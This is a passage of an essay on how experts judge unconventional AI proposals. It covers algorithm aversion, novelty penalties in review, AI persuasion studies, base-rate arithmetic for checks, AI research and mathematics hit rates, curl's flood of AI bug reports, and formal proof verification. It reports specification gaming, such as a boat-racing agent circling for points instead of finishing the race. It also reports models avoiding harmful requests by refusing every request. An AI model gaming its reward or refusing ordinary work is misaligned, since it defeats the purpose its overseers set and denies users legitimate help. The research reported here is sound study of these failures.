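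Perceived capability seems to matter even in medicine. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed a well-known set of experiments originally interpreted as showing that patients always prefer a human provider. Participants preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better. *In Praise of Computation* found people about evenly divided between a human and an algorithm across various settings. After learning something about the algorithm, a significant number switched to it, while a significant number ignored the information.

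This explanation is less encouraging for unconventional proposals than for routine forecasts. People can compare track records when a machine has made hundreds of similar predictions. But if it proposes a kind of catalyst nobody has tried, it has no record with that kind, and a chemist has to decide how much its successes with ordinary catalysts should count.

Whether people have to act also makes a difference. A review summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* separated studies in which people only evaluated advice from those in which they had to decide whether to follow it, and found a strong preference for human advice in the latter. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked participants to evaluate answers to economic questions, varied what they were told about the source, and found no systematic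 preference for human answers. A survey that asks chemists to rate machine designs could therefore overstate how ready they would be to accept those designs with their own budget at stake.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion and found that the remedies reduced it modestly, with a pooled effect of 0.23.

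However, letting people adjust a strange proposal is a risky way to get them to accept it. A forecast that someone changes by two points is roughly the same forecast. But a Go player who accepted move 37 only if he could shift the stone from the fifth line to the fourth would have played the ordinary move that every professional already knew. Experts who are allowed to adjust an unconventional design will tend to move it towards what they would have done anyway, and may remove the part that made it worth trying.

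### Labels on identical work

Most advice experiments use numbers, but since about 2022 researchers have increasingly tested reactions to whole works, such as stories, pictures and scientific papers. The best of these experiments change only whether a work is labelled as human or AI. *Know Your Author* (2026), which applies this method to short fiction, points out that much of the evidence for an "AI penalty" comes from comparing different human and AI works, so people might have preferred the human work because it was better.

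In experiments that hold the work constant, people still mark it down when they learn that AI was involved. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning if the label said that an AI had made them. In a set of 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, learning that someone had used AI reduced participants' trust, whether or not they had already suspected it. A study that predates today's language models also found that readers favoured news articles with a human byline over the same articles with a computer's.

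In the painting study, viewers rated identical pictures as less novel when they thought a machine had made them. If reviewers do the same with research, a strange idea that would look original coming from a person might look derivative or random coming from a machine.

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when works are unlabeled, people tend to credit the ones they like to humans, whatever the true source. People who do this will rarely see a machine-made picture that changes their minds about machines, because they will assume that the good ones are human work. This mistake would be harder to make with proposals from a named AI system, but referees could easily make it when they read anonymous papers and suspect that some of the authors used AI.

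How people judge paintings and stories is a poor guide to how they judge catalysts, though, because much of the value people find in art comes from believing a person made it, and they don't need a catalyst to express anything. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) is the label experiment closest to scientific review. It gave AI reviewers identical papers with different statements about how the authors had used AI. Saying that AI had only assisted made no detectable difference to the ratings. Some reviewers gave lower ratings when the statement said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all of them did when it said AI had done all the work.

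These reviewers were AI systems, so the experiment is not direct evidence about human referees. But journals that use such systems would introduce the same bias into the first stage of review. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* also notes that the obvious response for authors is to understate what the AI did. Journals would then lose the information they need to find out how often machine-made papers are right.

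### Novel ideas from people

A penalty for strangeness would affect machine proposals even if reviewers didn't mind that a machine wrote them. The best experimental evidence comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), for which Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues designed a real grant competition at a leading research university. They randomly assigned evaluators to medical research proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. This meant that a proposal could not score low because it had gone to reviewers who happened to dislike its field.

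Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own area of expertise. The group's 2012 working paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, estimated that each standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's rank by about 4.5 percentile points, or roughly seven places among 150 proposals. A penalty of that size would change the outcome for many proposals near the funding line, though not for an excellent one. The most unconventional proposals, several standard deviations from the average, would drop much further if the penalty grows in proportion.

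The finding about expertise makes it hard for a hospital or grant agency to choose who should review a strange proposal from a machine. The closest specialist is likely to score it most harshly but is also best placed to find a real flaw. Harsh scores alone do not show that specialists are wrong. The experiment measured scores, and nobody can observe what the rejected projects would have produced. If very novel projects fail more often, lower scores may be correct.

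In "The Bias Against Creativity" (2012), Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo tested whether people have a bias against creativity that they don't report. They made some students feel uncertain, for example by offering a payment that depended on a lottery, and then timed how quickly the students paired words about creativity and practicality with pleasant and unpleasant words. The students said they valued creativity, but those in the uncertain group associated creativity with unpleasant words more readily than they did practicality. In a second experiment, the researchers led some students to be less tolerant of uncertainty, and those students rated an idea for a self-cooling running shoe as less creative than other students did.

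If this is right, people may fail to recognise an idea as creative when they feel unsure, and an opaque machine proposal makes nearly everyone unsure. However, measuring reaction times to words is very different from observing a decision about a chemical plant, and the experiments tested students who had little at stake. The grant competition is better evidence that novelty counts against a proposal in practice, and Mueller and her colleagues offer one possible reason why.

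### Machine ideas and machine verdicts before human judges

In *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues invited the public to propose businesses for a circular economy, in which firms reuse materials instead of throwing them away, and gave the same brief to the summer 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Each of 300 evaluators then rated 13 of the 234 proposals. The evaluators rated the human ideas more novel on average, and the exceptionally novel ideas were also more likely to come from people. They rated GPT-4's ideas higher for environmental and financial value.

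The evaluators rated different ideas from humans and machines, so the ratings cannot show whether they were biased against machines. The ratings do show that a machine's ideas need not be strange. GPT-4 tended to produce sensible proposals close to the common patterns in its training data, so a reviewer who disliked novelty would have objected more to the human ideas. But GPT-4's ideas were conventional partly because of how it was prompted. When Boussioux and colleagues told it to make each solution differ from the ones before, its ideas became more novel without becoming less valuable. Today's models are also much more capable than the one in the study. And a judge's rating is only a forecast of how an idea will do, which may prove wrong once someone carries the idea out.

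*The Narrative AI Advantage?* describes a related field experiment in which AI judged the ideas. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures with a social purpose, and recruited 72 experts and 156 other volunteers to screen 48 real entries to its 2024 health equity challenge. The screeners assessed some entries alone and others after seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, either by itself or with a written rationale.

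Screeners who saw a recommendation from GPT-4 were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often they followed GPT-4 on objective criteria, which they could verify by reading the application. On subjective criteria, such as the quality of an idea, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as the other screeners.

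The written reasons therefore had the most influence where screeners were least able to check them. GPT-4 produced both its verdict and its reasons by generating plausible text. Lane and colleagues stress that the reasons were not a record of how it had reached the verdict. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked around more also overrode it more often. Closer attention may have made them more critical, or people who already disagreed may have gone looking for support.

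This experiment shows that automation bias, usually described as a cause of false acceptances, could equally cause false dismissals, because screeners were following a machine's advice to reject human ideas. Nobody funded all 48 ventures to see which would work, so we don't know whether those rejections were mistakes. An institution flooded with machine proposals might use a machine to screen them. If the screening model rates familiar ideas more highly, its written reasons could make a prejudice against strange ideas look like careful judgement.

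### Why a persuasive rationale is weak evidence

AI systems can now argue better than most people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

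The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public. Forty-three of the debaters tried again after coaching in which they could practise against the AI and read what it would have said in their place, but they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than it did. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

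The AI's advantage seems to come from making more factual claims. It made about 37 per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners' sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false, with a correlation of 0.05.

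These were conversations about politics and charity with paid volunteers, so they don't show that an AI could persuade a chemist to choose a bad catalyst. Prior knowledge gave some protection, though not much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. The effect also faded, from an initial shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, but that wouldn't help a committee that votes within hours of hearing a presentation.

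Labelling messages as AI-generated may not make them less persuasive either, judging by earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. This seems to conflict with the painting experiments because the two kinds of study measure different things. A person can give a machine's essay a low mark and still believe what it said.

A good argument used to be better evidence than it is now. The reason is a matter of probability. How much a convincing rationale should raise anyone's confidence depends on how much more often right proposals come with one than wrong proposals do:

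odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of a convincing rationale if the proposal is right ÷ chance of one if it is wrong)

If ten of 100 proposals are right, human authors might write a convincing case for nine of those ten but only 18 of the 90 wrong ones, because it is hard to argue well for something false without noticing the problem. Of the 27 convincing proposals, nine are right, so being convincing raises a proposal's chance of being right from 10% to 33%. An AI system that can write a convincing case for nine proposals in ten, right or wrong, produces 90 convincing proposals, of which nine are right. Each still has only a 10% chance of being right, even though the reader feels much more confident in it.

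Real systems probably fall between these cases, since even a fluent writer can make a better case for a correct idea than for a wrong one. But this advantage shrinks as the writing improves, unless the system's ability to recognise its own errors improves at the same rate.

Experiments on AI advice support this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people who used AI systems for tasks such as choosing a product or working out a diagnosis. It reports that explanations alone can lead people to rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while citations and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, but descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising.

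A rationale is therefore useful mainly for the claims in it that a reader can test. If an AI's rationale is that its catalyst works because it binds carbon monoxide weakly, a chemist knows to measure the binding. Until she does, the rationale gives her little evidence about whether the catalyst works.

Researchers do not always check the output of AI tools. Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers think aloud while they explored literature with AI tools. The tools' uniformly confident tone made it hard for them to see which outputs needed the most scrutiny. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people after a short session with a system for writing literature reviews that required them to approve its work at set points. Of the 63, 22 said they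 would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. The survey recorded what people said they would do, not what they did, but it suggests that people can easily come to approve work without checking it, even when approval is compulsory.

### An experiment that would separate the two

None of these studies varies the source of an idea and its strangeness independently. The advice experiments use ordinary estimates, the label experiments use ordinary works, and the grant competition had only human applicants. We therefore can't assume that the two penalties add up when a machine proposes something strange. Reviewers might forgive strangeness in a machine because they expect it, as Go players eventually did with AlphaGo. Or they might trust a machine with routine work but dismiss it as broken when it proposes something odd.

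A simple experiment would settle this. Researchers would start with proposals whose results are known but unpublished, such as catalysts that a company has already tested. A separate panel of chemists who do not know the results would sort the proposals into designs they might have tried and designs they would not have tried. The researchers would then pick equal numbers from each group, with the same share of working designs in both, and describe them all in the same style. They would randomly tell each reviewer that a given design came from either an AI system or a chemist the reviewer does not know. Each reviewer would get money to test a few designs and a bonus for every one that works.

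How often reviewers chose to test each of the four types of design would show what influenced their choices. The figures here are invented to show the patterns.

| What drives the reviewers | Ordinary design, human | Ordinary design, AI | Strange design, human | Strange design, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of machines | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Distrust of strangeness | 40% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
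| Both, independently | 40% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| Distrust of strange ideas only when a machine has them | 40% | 40% | 40% | 25% |

The designs in every column must succeed equally often, because if strange or machine designs failed more often, reviewers would be sensible to avoid them. Including both successes and failures in every column would also show whether reviewers can tell them apart, which matters more than whether they are generous.

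The last pattern in the table is the hardest to detect, because it depends on a difference between two differences. The researchers would need about 2,600 independent judgements, roughly 650 for each type of design, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points between the two differences. That is only a little more than the 2,130 judgements that Boudreau and colleagues collected in a single grant competition.

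The result would be much more useful if half of the reviewers could run a quick, cheap bench test before committing their money. If the penalty for strange machine designs disappeared in that half, the reviewers had been cautious because they had no way to check the designs, and a laboratory could address the problem by buying equipment. If they rejected the designs without using the test, better equipment would not help.

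## How often unconventional machine proposals are right

How sceptical people should be of unconventional machine proposals depends on how often they are right. If they are rarely right, passing a check is also a less reliable sign that a proposal is correct, by a larger margin than most people expect.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 machine proposals, of which 20 are right. Its check passes 90% of right proposals and 5% of wrong ones, so 18 right proposals and 49 wrong ones get through. Only 27% of the proposals that pass are right, even though the check is good, because so many of the original proposals were wrong.

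Passing this check multiplies the odds that a proposal is right by 18, which is 90% divided by 5%. A second check of the same quality multiplies them by 18 again if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. About 16 right proposals and two or three wrong ones then remain, so 87% are right, though this figure depends heavily on the starting hit rate.

| Share right at the start | Share right after one check | Share right after two independent checks |
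|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 39% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 20% | 82% | 99% |

Making the second check independent of the first is the hard part. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, all 67 proposals pass again and the share that are right stays at 27%. If it keeps the 18 right ones and catches only ten of the 49 wrong ones, the share rises to 32%. Running the same simulation twice is not an independent check, and asking an AI model to review its own proof quite possibly isn't either.

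Checking pays when the chance that a proposal is right, multiplied by the value of a right one, exceeds the cost of the check:

*p* × *V* > *c*

This is the rule behind the earlier example, in which a ten-hour check that could save 500 hours broke even at a hit rate of 2%. It assumes that the check is never wrong. If a laboratory acts on whatever passes, it also has to count the right proposals it misses and the losses from wrong ones:

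*p* × *s* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L* > *c*

Here *s* is the share of right proposals that pass, *f* is the share of wrong ones that pass, and *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong one. With the figures above and a loss of 20 hours, the check is worth about eight hours per proposal. With a loss of 300 hours, acting after one check would waste more time than it saved, since 49 failures would waste 14,700 hours and 18 successes would save 9,000. After a second independent check, the successes would save about 8,100 hours and the failures would waste about 735. The laboratory only has to run the second check on the 67 proposals that pass the first, so the second check can be much slower and more expensive.

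### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Researchers have mostly measured how well AI proposals turn out without separating the unconventional ones from the rest. Studies of research ideas come closest to making this distinction, because they include novelty ratings.

In a 2024 Stanford study, experts who did not know the source of research ideas about language technology rated an AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested how good such ideas were in practice. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, 24 from AI and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed without knowing the ideas' source.

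Scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas after people carried them out. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas' average effectiveness score fell from 6.0 to 4.1, while the human ideas' score stayed at 4.8. The AI ideas' novelty score fell from 5.8 to 4.7, while the human ideas' score stayed at 4.9. The human ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The statistical evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more is much stronger.

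The study's AI was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so its scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The researchers also had to keep the core method they were given, whereas scientists free to change it would have repaired or dropped a weak idea. The finding about the reviewers should stay relevant for longer. Their scores before execution were mostly weak predictors of scores afterwards, and for AI ideas the excitement scores before and after were moderately negatively correlated. Expert review of a written proposal is therefore a poor first check, and approval should only slightly raise the estimated chance that the proposal is right.

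Newer agents can carry out research as well as suggest it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and web access to write a paper. The researchers who had submitted the original papers gave the agent's versions overall scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

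One of the rejected papers scored three out of four for originality, so originality was not the main problem. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. But they then rejected those hypotheses after testing them on small hand-picked or artificial datasets, and these rejections may themselves have been mistaken. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and continued with the same approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

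Two papers are too few to estimate a rate. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be a quirk of one model.

Blind peer review would have kept the graders from knowing the source, but its decisions are noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets in.

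### Attempts that a computer can score

Mathematics offers cleaner figures, because software can reject a wrong proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of these problems, chose ones he considered difficult and significant. Five AI models each got one attempt at every problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write the proof in the formal language Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

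Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five. Its successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, because almost all the money went on failed attempts. Success rates also varied greatly between problems. Astra solved one of the five on all six attempts and two others on only one attempt in three, and it made 172 attempts at problems it never solved.

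The 3% success rate counts every attempt, including the failures that someone has to pay to compute. A mathematician who reads only the verified proofs would see a rate close to 100%. Failed attempts produce no verified proof, so nobody has to read them, and nearly every proof that passes the software is right, provided the formal statement matches the original problem.

Requiring Lean also makes the models look weaker than they are. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find the right argument but reach its spending limit before finishing the formal version.

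These figures went out of date within weeks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had solutions by 29 October, many of them among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. This share is not a success rate, because it includes solutions from anyone and nobody knows how many attempts failed.

The same gap affects most announcements of AI discoveries. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* calls the number of problems attempted "the missing number". OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Fixing the list of problems in advance only partly solves this. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published First Proof, ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had not released, and OpenAI claimed to have solved six. Anthropic's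 *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) objected that an earlier OpenAI model had apparently solved some of them before the challenge came out, and that at least one prompt recommended a specific technique. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the paper quotes the prompt, which does contain the recommendation.

A low hit rate does little harm when proposals can be scored quickly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, out of small language models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a model for about half an hour, receive a score and try again. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, and they beat experienced human researchers' best ideas on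 all seven behaviours for which the researchers had proposed any.

That comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result came from the best of roughly 150 methods. If all of those methods were equally useless, random variation alone would still put the best about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by using another benchmark that the agents never saw. On that benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours, so the improvement was not just luck.

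The experiment also provides a little evidence on whether more novel methods perform worse. In two extra runs, the agents could only pursue methods that another AI model rated as novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for one behaviour and from 42 to 66 for the other, well above the scores for human ideas, and the more novel methods sometimes worked better. Two runs scored by an AI judge are weak evidence, but they show no sign that unconventional methods must do worse when every method is tested.

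Laboratory work can have high hit rates too. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that 354 of 1,320 proteins designed by Claude attached to their targets in laboratory tests. That is 27%, compared with the 10–15% it gives as typical. But Claude was operating an existing design process, so many of these proteins were probably conventional. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most of the recent AI discoveries come from areas where results can be verified relatively quickly. Hit rates from those areas are a poor guide to medicine, where it may be years before a trial shows that a proposal is wrong.

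### Strangeness as a goal and as a warning

Most of these systems search for proposals that work, and any novelty is incidental. In a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Jamshid Sourati and James Evans deliberately looked for strange ideas. As Foley & Lardner's *Beyond the Polanyi Paradox* explains, they gave their model authorship records as well as the content of research papers, so it could estimate how many scientists work near each of the topics a possible discovery would connect. If many researchers work near both a material and a useful property, someone will probably connect the two soon, but if hardly anyone does, even a sound connection may go unnoticed for a long time.

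Sourati and Evans used this information about scientists to predict which discoveries they would make next, which improved the model's predictions in materials science by as much as 400%. They also generated what they called "alien" hypotheses by steering the model away from the crowd. These hypotheses look plausible from the research, but few people are in a position to think of them.

The 400% figure describes only the first use. It shows that the next discovery depends heavily on who happens to be working nearby, which is a good reason to think that scientists overlook promising ideas for social reasons. The figure does not measure how often the alien hypotheses are right. Past discoveries cannot be used to measure that either, because the method is designed to pick ideas that people have not pursued, so someone has to test them.

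Strangeness can also be a sign of specification gaming, in which a machine exploits a flaw in the test to score well in a way that defeats the test's purpose. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that OpenAI had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

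The 2026 alignment experiment is a less colourful example. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve a model's score on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests of the same behaviour, so they used three to five benchmarks at once. They also disqualified any method that damaged the model's general abilities, since a model can avoid complying with harmful requests by refusing every request. Some of the agents' methods and some of the human researchers' ideas failed this requirement.

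Loopholes tend to look strange because people usually design things with the purpose in mind, while a search program only optimizes a score. Suppose a program finds 100 engine parts that beat the record in a simulation. Four of the 80 familiar-looking parts exploit an error in the simulation, as do ten of the 20 bizarre ones. A bizarre part has a 50% chance of being worthless, compared with 5% for a familiar one. But the other ten bizarre parts are real improvements that no engineer would have drawn, so rejecting everything that looks odd would discard the search's most original results. The engineers should build the bizarre parts and test them on a bench, because running the simulation again would repeat its error.

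### What a flood does to an open channel

A good hit rate does not help much if proposals arrive faster than people can check them. A clear example is curl, a free data-transfer program with about 30 billion installations and a very small team of maintainers. Anyone can report a security flaw, and curl used to pay a bounty for real ones. AI tools made it easy to produce convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. After the number of such reports had grown for years, curl ended the bounty in early 2026.

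The bad reports then largely disappeared, but reports arrived even faster. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarises an April post by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had returned to about 15–16% while the number of reports had doubled. In May, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. The project temporarily suspended reporting in July. By late October, about ten new reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026.

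Good reports can take more work than bad ones, because maintainers have to reproduce each real flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. If that takes an average of two hours, ten reports a day take 20 hours. Each report may be worth checking, but the team cannot check them all, so it has to choose those with the highest expected value per hour of work.

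Some of curl's users advised Stenberg to ignore anything that involved AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replied that this would leave real vulnerabilities in place. He added that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months had involved AI to some extent, so a rule against AI would have rejected every one. Curl changed its intake rules instead. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October, reports of low and medium severity would go on a public page, where outsiders could help assess them.

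The hit rate also depends on what counts as right. On 5 November, Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities from its scanning service. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counted five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that described no bug and one that was completely wrong. The wrong one recommended replacing sound code with a version that would have created the flaw it warned about. Only 11% of the reports described a real vulnerability, but 91% described something that needed fixing. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, and he noted that curl had recently raised its own standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

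Another supplier, the security company AISLE, did much better. AISLE (2026) says curl accepted 28 of the 29 findings it submitted in August, and 24 of them led to entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. These figures come from a press release, and AISLE's findings were judged by a somewhat more lenient standard than Anthropic's were. In the same release, Stenberg credits the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings. People at AISLE were doing part of the checking that curl's maintainers would otherwise have done.

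### Whether a correct finding is new

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced on 23 September 2026 that the company's AI had found something new in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, the agents found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected about 3,500 for closer study and narrowed those down to 20. One agent noticed a long series of regularly spaced DNA repeats beside one enzyme. They resembled the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats beside the enzyme are copied into short pieces of RNA.

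Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years, and called the result "essentially the same finding" (Scripps News, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). His group had not published its work, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what they typed. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

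Both sides could be telling the truth, because they mean different things by "novel". Anthropic means new to the published literature, which already included the enzyme, as the company acknowledged, but apparently not its association with the repeats. Mestre says people already knew about that association. If he is right, the proposal was unconventional to nearly everyone except the few specialists closest to the subject.

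Mestre's claim also makes the finding more credible. If two groups found the same repeats independently, the repeats are less likely to be an artefact of how either group searched. The agreement would count for much less if Claude had absorbed the Copenhagen group's results. An outsider cannot easily tell which happened, because Anthropic controls the training records and had not published the exact prompts.

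Neither version shows that the system is useful. The repeats could be real and new to the literature even if the system cannot edit a gene, and Anthropic's scientists have not yet worked out what it does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected it "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", and shares in gene-editing companies fell after the announcement. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing".

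## What a computer-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

Proofs are the easiest AI proposals to check because software can do much of the checking. Mathematicians were arguing about how far to trust such software long before AI could write a proof. Two older proofs, each too long for people to check in full, did not receive a complete formal check until 29 and 16 years later.

### Two proofs that people could not check by hand

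The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries on any map different colours. To prove it in 1976, Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries. They showed that every map must contain at least one of them, and that the smallest map needing a fifth colour could not contain any. The second part took more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

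The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko did not doubt the four-color theorem, but he objected to its proof in his 1979 paper "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance". He argued that mathematicians should be able to survey a proof from beginning to end, and nobody had surveyed this one. Belief in the theorem therefore rested partly on evidence that a machine worked properly, much as belief in a laboratory result does. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a brilliant colleague called Simon, who publishes ordinary proofs for years, then starts reporting that he has himself verified results whose proofs are too long to print. His record is so good that the others accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko asked how an appeal to a computer differed from this.

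Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. If he was right, a better way of checking would remove the difficulty.

The part of Appel and Haken's proof meant for human readers was a weak point too. In the 1990s four mathematicians tried to read the proof and gave up, partly because this part was so tedious that they knew of nobody who had checked all of it. They wrote a simpler proof, which also needed a computer. Georges Gonthier then used a proof assistant called Coq to check an argument based on theirs, in 2005 according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. Most mathematicians had accepted the theorem long before, but they still lack a conceptually clear proof, as Tao points out in interviews summarised in Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*.

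The other case began in 1611, when Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with some 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* recruited 12 referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005. Hales was not satisfied with 99%, so he organised a project called Flyspeck to check the whole proof with proof assistants, which finished in 2014.

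Mathematicians eventually accepted both theorems as proved. The formal checks removed the remaining doubt about the proofs but did not make them easier to understand. In both cases, people had designed the argument and knew its outline before it was formally checked. With AI, a proof can pass the check before anyone understands it, including the person who announces it.

### How Lean checks a proof

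Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the recent results, began as a Microsoft project in 2013. Mathematicians first used it mainly on arguments they already knew. In 2021 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked its users to validate a complicated new proof, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts.

The talk slides of de Moura include a small example, the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. A proof of it goes through Lean in five steps:

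1. The author writes a definition. A whole number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1.
2. The author states the theorem: if *n* is odd, then *n* × *n* is odd.
3. The author supplies a proof. If *n* = 2*k* + 1, then *n* × *n* = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, which equals 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1. So 2*k*² + 2*k* is the whole number that the definition asks for.
4. Lean expands this into a fully detailed proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules. If the author had offered 2*k*² + *k* by mistake, the two sides of the equation would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.
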